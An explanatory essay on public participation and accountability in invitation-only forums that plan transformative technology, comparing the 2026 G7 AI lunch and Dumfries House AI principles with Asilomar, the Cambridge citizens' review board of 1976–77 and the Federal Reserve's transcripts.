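# Public participation and accountability in closed forums that plan transformative technology

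## What closed technology forums are and how they gain influence

A closed forum is an invitation-only meeting whose discussion is not open to the public or the press. Scientists, research institutes, governments and companies use such meetings to plan for technologies that will affect many people outside the room, from gene splicing in 1975 to advanced artificial intelligence in 2026. The convener is the person or body that calls the meeting, chooses the guests and usually drafts the agenda. "Agenda" here means the questions a meeting takes up, how the convener frames them and what the convener leaves out. Most closed forums have no legal power, but legislators and ministers have borrowed their ideas and wording, so people argue over who gets a say in them and whom the planners answer to.

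### Two gatherings in 2026

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, ended their annual summit at Évian-les-Bains in France with a working lunch on AI. The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to Chan (2026) in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron, Keir Starmer, Friedrich Merz and other leaders. Executives from Meta, Salesforce, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI, among others, were also on the guest list, according to Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026). Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, writes that company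 heads had joined a formal G7 session only once before, in 2011, and that no G7 leader is an expert on AI.

Access to the technology was already contentious. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and the company had responded by shutting them down for everyone.

The lunch was closed to the press, so outsiders learned about it piecemeal. The French presidency said the agenda was infrastructure, networks and regulation. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told CNBC that it included cyber and biological risks, and Exame also listed the protection of minors, a personal priority of Altman's. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, includes remarks that the reporter confirmed afterwards, such as Altman's plea to the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like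 mine." Altman and Hassabis both asked for an international body to set standards for AI. The governments' reaction is harder to establish. Semafor reported "a coalescing" around the idea, but the phrase was Lehane's. An OpenAI official was also the source for the report that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the financial crisis. Much of what the public heard about the governments' reaction therefore came from OpenAI, which had a stake in it.

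The second gathering took place on 17 September at Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of King Charles's charity. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs off-the-record conferences, organised it. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, published beforehand, reported that about 30 guests were expected and that there was no published agenda, attendee list or promise of a readout. Buckingham Palace kept the date secret until the last moment and did not release the full guest list, as Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on the day. Reporters identified some guests: Hassabis, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details,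 according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026).

The King spoke at the start and left the talks to the guests. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) quotes him asking for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Huang, speaking next, said that companies should hold back any product that was not safe enough and keep engineering. That was roughly the whole public record for eleven weeks, until the organisers announced a text of ten principles on 4 December in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). They said the text had "evolved through further confidential discussions". AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) highlights the requirements that humans always stay in control and that AI be safe, honest and transparent by design. The Next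 Web had feared that the public record might show only that the meeting happened. The organisers did publish its conclusions, but not the arguments that led to them.

### Four kinds of forum

Closed forums differ in who convenes them and in what the guests are able to do once they leave.

Scientists sometimes meet to discuss the hazards of their own research, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar in California in 1975. The people who write the rules at such a meeting are largely the people who will have to follow them, so they can apply the rules immediately, without waiting for a legislature, but they also have a conflict of interest.

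Institutes run invitation-only conferences that mix guests from several professions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes its "invite-only conferences" in *Asilomar AI Principles*, which is named after a text that came out of the institute's 2017 meeting. Institutes largely choose how much to disclose. St George's House, a conference centre at Windsor Castle, held a two-day consultation on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *AI* (2023), states that the organisers "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias from the discussion, and the centre published a list of participants with their employers. Outsiders can disagree with that agenda because the organisers disclosed it, but they could not do the same for the September meeting at Dumfries House.

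Government-hosted summits usually end in a text that states endorse, such as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Much of the negotiation is private, but ministers have to defend the result at home.

Private talks between executives and political leaders may leave no text of their own. The Évian lunch left none, although it took place during an official summit that issued a statement. Much of the lunch's significance came from who sat with whom. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, interpreted it as the moment when AI companies took part as "quasi-diplomatic players" rather than as outside technical advisers.

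Meetings do not always fit one category. An institute organised the Dumfries House meeting, a head of state hosted it, a minister attended, and company executives were the main attraction. Some forums also help prepare others. Ditchley says it convened a preliminary discussion, with Chinese participants, for the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported on a closed-door event in New Delhi that India's technology ministry had designated an official preliminary to its own AI summit. Participants in these earlier discussions may narrow the questions before ministers discuss them in public.

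### Influence without legal power

Part of a forum's influence comes from defining the problem. The theme at Évian was how to make deployment safe, rapid and effective, so a guest who thought some systems should not be deployed at all would have had to challenge the theme itself. At Dumfries House the problem was still in dispute. Amodei had just written that the industry might need to slow down, and had proposed, among other things, a coordinated plan among companies and countries. Huang, who had criticised calls for a slowdown, described safety as something for each company to handle through testing. The definition matters because a race between firms calls for an agreement among them, while careful engineering can be left to each firm, which gives governments much less to do.

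A forum's written statements spread further than its discussions. An official who needs language on AI at short notice can copy it from a document that eminent people have already approved. A California resolution, for example, includes the 23 principles from the 2017 conference, according to its text on LegiScan, a site that tracks American bills. This is good evidence that the wording spread but poor evidence that anyone's conduct changed, since a resolution of this sort expresses a view and regulates nobody. The Future of Life Institute's statement that the principles are "broadly recognized as formative" is the organiser's judgment of its own conference.

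Meetings also build networks. Altman held one-to-one meetings with many heads of state at Évian and, according to Axios, heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies as dependable partners. The King said in December that he hoped the relationships formed since September would last and speed up the "practical implementation" of the principles. Minutes do not record this kind of influence. An executive who has had lunch with a treasury secretary can later phone the secretary directly, which a trade unionist who was not there cannot do.

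The last step is uptake, when a body with formal power, such as a regulator or a funder, adopts a forum's conclusions. Évian was unusually well placed for this because people with formal power took part. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other nations access to advanced American models. In their joint statement (G7, 2026), the leaders asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information in light of recent frontier models. Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed on common standards for assessing AI models, which is close to what Altman and Hassabis wanted.

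How much of this the lunch caused is unclear. Officials usually draft summit texts well in advance, and the American ban on foreign access would have had leaders thinking about the subject even without the executives. Governments do tend to keep the commitments in such texts. Kirton, of the G7 Research Group in Toronto, puts members' compliance with their past commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%, and with the AI, quantum and digital commitments of the 2025 summit at 91%. But governments often promise what they already intend to do, so high compliance does not by itself show that the promises changed their behavior.

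The Dumfries House principles are too new for anyone to have measured their uptake, but an early sign could come from the G20, a wider group of large economies. Britain takes over its presidency in January 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit that November. If phrases from the principles appear in that agreement, wording from a private discussion will have entered an intergovernmental text in little more than a year. That may never happen, because the United States has been asking the G20 not to create mechanisms for governing AI, as The Next Web noted.

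### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens divided it into three conditions, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies them to the governance of AI. The information condition is that outsiders can observe what the actor does. The debate condition is that a competent body can require the actor to justify its conduct. The judgment condition is that this body can impose consequences for poor performance. Rost considers all three effective in the American regulation of AI medical devices. Makers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation.

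Dumfries House does much worse. On information, outsiders now have the ten principles, the King's speech and the names of the main companies that contributed. Because the discussions were confidential, they cannot see the drafts, the disagreements, or any proposal dropped between September and December.

Debate is almost entirely missing. Before the meeting, Nvidia did not answer Politico's questions and DeepMind would not comment on Hassabis's movements; neither company had to. Narayan is the partial exception, since members of Parliament can question a minister. Burnham faced a parliamentary committee on AI four days before the launch, but he was answering for the government's plans.

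The organisers state that they do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", and no body can penalise a company that signs up in spirit and then does as it likes. Journalists and employees can now compare a company's conduct with a published text, which might embarrass the company, but that is a mild consequence and depends on somebody noticing.

Organisers of a closed forum can reasonably say they have nothing to answer for while they are only holding a conversation that binds nobody. That defence is much weaker once they publish a framework meant to guide other people's choices and launch it at Buckingham Palace.

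The word "accountability" can mislead here. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as placing human responsibility and accountability at the centre of AI's future. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, took this to mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life. Both uses of the word concern companies answering for their products. A forum can publish admirable principles on that subject while doing nothing to make itself accountable for them.

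### The Chatham House Rule

Many closed forums work under the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. Ditchley has its own version, the "Ditchley Rule", printed in a 2025 conference programme (Ditchley Foundation, 2025). Participants may use the substance of what they hear but may never tell an outsider who said it. They also attend in a personal capacity, not as spokespeople for a country or institution.

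A convener can observe either rule and still publish the agenda and an unattributed summary, though people often take such rules to mean that a meeting is secret. The Ditchley programme itself allows for a note afterwards. But the rules do remove the link between a claim and the person who made it. A reader of the summary may learn that "some participants" opposed a licence for new models, but not whether they were academics or the companies that would have needed the licence. An unattributed remark therefore does not meet Bovens's debate condition, which requires someone who can be questioned.

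### The public, civil society and affected groups

Conveners who want to look open often say that civil society was present. Ditchley's announcement lists civil society among the contributors to the Dumfries House Principles, alongside government, academia and philanthropy. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, charities, churches and campaigns. These groups have their own staff, members and positions, and are not elected to speak for everyone else. The public is the whole population, most of whom belong to no group with a view on AI. Affected groups are the people a particular decision will affect most, whether or not they are organised.

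In a meeting on AI in call centres, for example, the union is civil society, and the affected group is the call-centre workers, including those who never joined the union. The public includes the centres' customers and many people who will never call one. These three groups may want different things.

Wilton Park's *Children in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a policy dialogue at a British conference centre that treated civil society organisations and young people as separate groups. The organisers invited both, and the young people designed and led the opening session. The distinction matters because a children's charity can speak about children with authority but is run by adults.

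Public input, in the strict sense, means views gathered from people whom the convener did not invite as experts, officials or company representatives. A Vatican adviser's views therefore don't count. Elected leaders, several of whom were at Évian, are a harder case because they do represent the public. "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules," Altman said there, as quoted in Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*, but citizens were present only through their heads of government. The palace intended the Dumfries House talks to advance thinking on principles that industry leaders, experts and "broader society could champion", according to Chan (2026) in *The king and AI*. This gives the public the role of supporting the principles once others have worked them out.

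## Deciding whether the public is owed a say

People have long disputed whether the public is owed more than a chance to support principles that others have written, and they have argued it most thoroughly over gene splicing. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, should continue under strict guidelines. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued rules based largely on their discussions. Critics objected that a small group had decided for everyone. The organisers replied that they had acted responsibly and that events had proved them right.

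### The case for asking

Consent is the most basic argument. Its premises are that nobody should expose other people to a serious risk without their agreement, and that the people at the meeting are about to do so. A board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied it to gene splicing in a report that *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reprints in part. The residents wrote that knowledge cannot justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, two scholars of science and democracy, extend the argument from physical danger to social change. In *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing* (2018), they warn that well-intentioned research could bring humanity closer to a future "it has not assented to and might not want".

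It is hard to decide whose consent counts. When Cambridge residents worried about a planned Harvard laboratory, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee asked why anyone was talking only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism would concern the whole world. He meant to calm people down, but his question exposed the weak point of the argument for consent. If everyone is affected, no convener can ask everyone, and a single refusal could block anything. The argument therefore can't justify requiring literal consent, but it can support a more modest claim, that the people who would bear a risk should get a hearing before others decide to impose it. It also doesn't apply to a meeting that imposes nothing.

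Another argument is that specialists are good at seeing the dangers their training covers but may miss others. If people outside the profession are better placed to see some important dangers, a forum of specialists will plan badly however honest its members are. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha make this case in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay about gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They write that the scientists at Asilomar concentrated on keeping engineered organisms inside the laboratory and did not consider releasing them on purpose. They interpret the later fights over genetically modified crops, including lawsuits, boycotts and wrecked research plots, as the public reopening all the questions the meeting had left out.

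Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, made a similar complaint at a scientific meeting in February 2025. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), she said Asilomar's omissions included agricultural consolidation, excessive privatisation and ethics, and that they occurred because only scientists attended. She was wrong about the attendance, since *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) counts company and government representatives and 16 journalists among the guests. But her complaint still holds, because company staff, officials and reporters do not obviously represent the views of farmers or consumers.

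The crop controversy shows that many people cared about other questions, but it is weaker evidence that they had better answers. A small episode in Cambridge comes closer to showing that. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the biotechnology company Biogen met the same board of residents in 1980 to discuss a laboratory it was planning there. The board's inquiry found that many nearby buildings relied on wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said that the organism was not dangerous, but the incident showed that it had been sensible to ask about the drains.

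People who stand to gain from a technology tend to judge it favorably, often without noticing, and participants in technology forums usually stand to gain. Park and Thacher, writing in an activist magazine, reported that the panel that drafted the NIH rules consisted mostly of scientists who already used the techniques or planned to. Forty years later, a group of prominent biologists and ethicists held a retreat in Napa, California, on editing human genes. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, notes that they openly described themselves as "interested stakeholders", acknowledging the interest that critics object to.

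People with a stake in a technology can evidently restrain themselves. Before Asilomar, scientists had proposed a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed it. The argument still shows that people with a stake should not be the only judges, but it doesn't show that the public must be included. A panel of retired judges, or of scientists from an unrelated field, would satisfy it just as well. To show that the public should have a say, a critic has to add one of the other arguments.

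The remaining argument concerns trust. People are less willing to accept a policy that others made for them in private, so a forum that leaves them out will face resistance later. In a 2025 essay for *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that self-regulation by scientists may win public acquiescence in the short run but has ended in "reactive distrust". Parthasarathy describes "a growing crisis of public trust" among people who feel the effects of science policy but have little chance to shape it. Some biologists have come to a related view. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the scientist Michael Imperiale, who recalls that so few people did this kind of work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. He now thinks that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

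The trust argument is hard to check historically. Cambridge Day, in an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the city's debate, points out that Americans in 1976 were still shaken by Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee experiments, any of which could have made them suspicious of a laboratory. Openness can also reduce trust. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the scientists' willingness to pause their work as an admission of guilt. Conveners are also more likely to abuse this argument than the others, because someone who wants only to be trusted can stage a consultation after the real decisions have been made. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut criticise such scripted exercises as severely as they do Asilomar.

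### The case against

Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who organised Asilomar and later won a Nobel Prize, defended the meeting for decades. In *Nature* in 2008, he stressed that scientists had raised the alarm about gene splicing, rather than the politicians, religious groups or journalists one might expect. He gave a fuller defence in a 1995 essay with Maxine Singer, a fellow organiser. They argued that scientists had acted promptly while the facts were uncertain, and that officials had then adopted strict guidelines and relaxed them as knowledge accumulated. After twenty years and millions of experiments, they wrote, nobody had documented a hazard to public health, and most of the experiments no longer needed regulation.

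Berg and Singer credited public debate with producing a consensus for the cautious approach, and they wanted more of it on genetic testing and on genetic changes that parents pass to their children. But they thought experts should settle the urgent safety question first, and society should take up the ethics once the applications were no longer speculative. They explained that they had left ethics out on purpose, partly because time at Asilomar was short.

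They also saw a threat to their own model in the growing ties between universities and companies, which they wrote "challenge our ability to maintain the openness and trust" on which basic research depends. Academic scientists at a meeting like Asilomar could expect rivals to test their claims in print, whereas company researchers often have to keep their results secret. If Berg's defence relies on that openness, it applies poorly to the Évian lunch, where the industry side was mostly company executives.

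Speed is a further reason to leave the public out. Consultation takes time, and in a fast-moving field its results may be out of date when they arrive. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who chaired international summits on gene editing in 2015 and 2018, thought even formal rules were "probably not a good idea" while the science was changing so quickly, according to slides by Hurlbut (2019). Cambridge suspended some gene-splicing research for about seven months while residents studied it. The final extension made no difference to Harvard, whose new laboratory was still months from completion, but it held up MIT, which had rooms ready, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a Harvard Crimson report from January 1977. The objection is therefore weaker when a convener consults the public early, while people are still building the laboratory, because the consultation then delays research much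 less.

People also speak more freely in private. Executives may admit a safety problem to competitors that they would never mention in front of reporters, and a forum may exist precisely to hear such admissions. Scheffler recounts that in 1982 Alfred Vellucci, the Cambridge mayor who had led the opposition to gene splicing, privately told the head of another biotechnology company that he wanted its tax revenue and jobs in the city but would "roast" him at the public hearing. The executive learned the mayor's real position and the public did not, which also illustrates why outsiders distrust private meetings. Candour is a reason to close a discussion, but a convener can still collect outside views beforehand.

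A more awkward objection is that organised groups turn up but the wider public rarely does. Park and Thacher report that many members of the People's Business Commission, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Coalition for Responsible Genetics Research attended the National Academy of Sciences' open forum on gene splicing in Washington in March 1977. Park and Thacher welcomed this, but found only one person speaking for organised workers, an official of a chemical workers' union. A convener who counts such a turnout as "the public" has in fact heard from the parts of civil society that have money and time.

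Closed meetings do not prevent lobbying either. In 1977 the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill on the research. The science journalist Victor McElheny recalls in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) that the governor vetoed it only after furious lobbying by biologists. The objection about lobbying is therefore a reason not to gather public input through open invitations, but a much weaker reason not to gather it at all.

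Some people think the public already has a say because voters choose legislators, who can overrule any forum, while a convener has no mandate to pick a few dozen citizens and treat them as the nation. This is persuasive when a legislature actually makes the decision, but in the case of gene splicing it did not. Senator Edward Kennedy, who complained that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy "in private", sponsored a bill for a national commission to regulate the work. The bill died in a House committee, partly, McElheny writes, because the committee's chair disliked the chair of the subcommittee drafting it. Legislators were free to act, and their failure to do so is some kind of decision. But Berg and Singer list the avoidance of restrictive national legislation among the good results of the scientists' conduct, and a defender of expert forums cannot very comfortably agree with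 them while also relying on the legislature as the public's representative.

The last objection, and probably the one conveners feel most strongly, is that the public lacks competence. The argument is that the questions before a technology forum are technical, people without training cannot answer them in the time available, and wrong answers could permit something dangerous or ban something useful. The history offers plenty of support for this objection. Vellucci told a hearing that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Berg and Singer blamed a science-fiction story, *The Andromeda Strain*, for fanning public fear. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute for Molecular Biology and sat on the NIH's advisory committee, feared that if non-scientists could question this research they would go on to question everything else. The essay *Who Decides Who Decides?* (1977)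 gives the objection as a matter of principle, since university teachers widely believe that outsiders to a field should not constrain inquiry within it, and letting citizens decide on gene splicing would set a precedent.

Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut dispute the first premise. They argue that public opposition to a technology usually reflects different ideas about how to live with it, and seldom a failure to understand it. Their reply works for questions of value but does not answer the competence argument on technical ones. Cambridge tried to find out whether ordinary residents can judge if an experiment is safe.

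### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a gene-splicing laboratory at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper put the story on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who had fought Harvard for years, called public hearings, and hundreds of people came. The city council suspended the research and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a citizens' board.

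Sullivan explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He refused because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists. He refused that too, since scientists were the ones in dispute and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds. He instead approached residents from different walks of life and parts of the city.

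The members included a nun who was secretary to a Catholic hospital's board, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a physician certified in infectious diseases, the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. The original chair, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and Hayes took over as chair. That left four men and four women to decide. Some accounts count eight members and others nine, probably because the commissioner had no vote.

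The board met twice a week for about four months, in both open and closed sessions. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials and eminent supporters of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that opposed it. Sullivan had given the board power to hire consultants, with his approval, and to request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' biohazard committees. The members treated the inquiry as a kind of court, and according to Scheffler they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard no laboratory could have met literally.

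The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead at P3 under the NIH guidelines, with additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The board also wanted mandatory safety training, monitoring for organisms that escaped into workers' bodies, and a community representative on each institution's biohazards committee. It asked the federal government to extend the rules to industry and to keep a registry of laboratory workers because, Krimsky wrote, the effects of some harmful agents might take years to appear.

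The council turned most of this into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Vellucci had first tried to ban the research outright. When that failed, he voted with the others, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) created a city biohazards committee to review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also prohibited the experiments the NIH ranked as most hazardous.

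Scientists on opposite sides thought the residents had judged well. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed, although he thought the bacterial rule would have been strict enough for the highest containment level. Baltimore, then at MIT, was less happy. He told his provost that the city forbade work which the NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Hayes explained that the board had taken the extra rules from the reports of other groups that had studied the research, and that the bacterial rule came from the University of Michigan. The board's members had not become biologists, but they had listened to experts who disagreed and chosen the precautions that seemed worth the trouble, roughly as a minister does with scientific advice.

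The case is good evidence that lay people can be competent in that narrower sense, but it is only one case, and a favourable one. No member had done biological research, but the board included a doctor of infectious diseases, a structural engineer and a sociologist, so it was not a cross-section of the city. Krimsky was also sympathetic to Science for the People. He later cited the board as proof that citizens can grasp a complex dispute, which is a fair claim, but he was assessing his own work. Cambridge also had Nobel laureates on both sides, so the board never had to depend on one set of experts. Park and Thacher thought that this, together with many local scientists' hostility to the official position, largely explained why the board could be so critical. If only a handful of companies understand a technology, a forum on it may not be able to find experts on both sides.

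The board also did not have to settle the questions on which Jasanoff and Hurlbut think the public has most to contribute, because its task was to judge risks to health. In its report, the board called the social and ethical issues profound, said they were outside its charge and asked for the broadest possible discussion of them elsewhere.

Later events in Cambridge bear on the trust argument. In 1978 the city repealed the ordinance by accident, and by the spring of 1979 its biohazards committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen got the rules revived, in a form it helped to negotiate. Its executives knew that Cambridge was stricter than anywhere else in the country, but they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one wrote that in Cambridge the battle had already "been fought" whereas neighbouring communities were uncertain. When another company, the Genetics Institute, planned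 a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville in 1981, 200 residents came to discuss it, and they were unmoved when one of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. The company gave up on the site and moved to Cambridge the following year. No citizen came to object at Biogen's hearing in Cambridge in 1982.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the strict ordinance unexpectedly made Cambridge friendly to business. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. The universities would have drawn many of them anyway, and by 1982 the city badly wanted the tax revenue. Still, Somerville was as close to the universities as some of Cambridge and also needed jobs, but it lacked a settled public process. This is better evidence for the trust argument than anything the critics of Asilomar offer at the national level.

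### A working test

Most of these arguments depend on how a meeting will affect people who are not there, which suggests a test that a convener can apply before sending invitations. The duty to seek public input is weak when the guests only exchange ideas, stronger when they make commitments for themselves, and strongest when they make plans for other people.

Twenty researchers who spend a weekend discussing whether a technology might go wrong impose nothing on anyone, so the consent argument does not apply. Their self-interest does little damage because they make no decisions. The reasons for privacy and speed are strongest here. Asking outsiders what worries them may still help the convener plan, but the convener does not owe the public a say.

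The scientists who joined the 1974 moratorium bound themselves by giving up their own experiments, and outsiders had little reason to complain that this restraint put them at risk. But a group that restrains itself also decides how strict to be, and a government may treat a voluntary code as a reason not to legislate. People who would suffer if the code were too loose, such as laboratory technicians or neighbours, therefore have a claim to comment on it before the group adopts it.

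Once a forum writes guidelines for a regulator or a framework for a whole industry, all four arguments for public participation apply. The guests are helping to impose risks or restrictions on others, they have a stake in the answer, they will have missed things, and the people affected may refuse to go along. The convener then owes the public a real opportunity to change the text, and inviting a charity or a union is not enough.

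Meetings drift from one stage to another. The Napa group met in January 2015 to "initiate an informed discussion", and within about three months it had called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing. The Dumfries House talks led to a published framework within three months. A convener should therefore judge a meeting by what is likely to happen to its results and give little weight to its stated purpose. If ministers are coming, or the organisers plan to publish principles, the meeting is already close to planning for others.

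Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha would object that the test exempts the stage when the most important choices are made. Early, informal conversations fix which questions seem worth asking, and by the time a forum produces guidelines, the public can only react to questions that others have chosen. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) opposed an international commission on gene editing partly because a single body would set the agenda for everyone. The objection is strong, and the argument about what experts miss supports it, since an overlooked danger is easiest to deal with at the start. But accepting it would attach a public duty to every private conversation about a technology, and conveners would either ignore the duty or stop talking. The test leaves some risk of narrow framing, but it imposes a duty that people might observe.

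Defenders of academic freedom would object from the other side. *Who Decides Who Decides?* describes the view that researchers who regulate their own work owe outsiders nothing beyond obeying the law. That view is easier to accept for work that stays on paper than for work that can physically reach the neighbours. Berg would probably have accepted a duty at the last stage, but only after the experts had dealt with safety, which is later than the test allows.

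People who rely on elected government can raise a subtler objection, that the duty to give the public a say belongs to the regulator who adopts a forum's text, because only the regulator has power over anyone. This is largely right where the regulator will publish a draft, invite comments and be free to reject the forum's wording, and the forum can then do less. The NIH's experience suggests caution about assuming that a regulator will do this. The agency's rules drew largely on the scientists' discussions at Asilomar, and the residents of Cambridge first had a serious chance to question them on the day the NIH issued them.

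## Deciding which parts of a meeting to close

A convener who owes the public a say may still have good reasons to hold part of the discussion in private. Those reasons vary by session, so closing a whole event because one session is sensitive usually excludes the public from more than necessary.

### What privacy does to a discussion

People find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public. According to *Secret Government* (2021), a book about the harms of publicity in politics, voters dislike politicians who change their minds, so politicians hold their positions and compromise becomes difficult. If the debate is secret, nobody outside can tell who changed position. The book's example, quoted in a review by the Independent Institute, is the convention that drafted the American constitution, whose delegates showed the public only the result. The same pressure to stay consistent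 makes it hard for a chief executive who has told investors that a product is safe to admit a doubt, or for a scientist to revise a well-known estimate of a risk.

Some information is also dangerous in itself. If a company finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, a regulator needs details that the public doesn't. This reason for closing a discussion is separate from candour and applies even if every guest would willingly discuss the finding in public.

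Privacy can also make a discussion worse. In a 2004 article, the political theorist Simone Chambers separates two benefits of publicity. It can make speakers examine their reasons, because they expect someone to challenge them, and it can make them look for reasons that people outside their own group could accept. Guests at a private meeting may still challenge one another plenty if they disagree, but they only need to convince the people in the room, and Chambers warns that a closed group can settle on arguments that merely serve its members. She doesn't think an audience solves the problem, since politicians who speak in public often flatter their listeners and give them shallow reasons.

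On this account, who attends the meeting matters a great deal. Executives from rival AI companies would probably challenge a weak technical claim quickly. They are much less likely to challenge the idea that their products should reach the market soon, because they all benefit from it, and nobody outside will know that it went unchallenged. Chambers told IVN, an American news site, that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be prepared to give "reasons and justifications" for doing so.

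*Secret Government* defends private deliberation by legislators, but only if someone outside can hold them to account and the body chooses its participants in a particular way. Legislators at least face elections, unlike the members of a technology forum. A forum that meets neither condition can't use this argument to justify closing its meetings.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Most of these claims are hard to test, because people who meet in secret rarely leave a record that researchers can compare with a public one. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, left such a record by accident. From the 1970s, its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, most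 members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that members of the Federal Open Market Committee tested half-formed ideas on each other and often changed their views. He feared that if they knew the public would read their words, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

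The episode is useful to researchers because the Fed didn't make the change to improve its discussions, and the change surprised most members. Until the autumn of 1993 they believed that nobody outside would ever read what they said, but from November they assumed that anyone could read it five years later.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use this episode. They modeled committee members who care about their reputations and compared how willing they would be to disagree in public and in private. They tested the model with a dataset built from the deliberations themselves, because FOMC votes are usually unanimous or close to it, even after a good deal of disagreement in the discussion. They found that members became less inclined to voice dissent from the chairman once they knew about the transcripts. This is the result that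 defenders of closed meetings usually want, and it supports part of Greenspan's warning.

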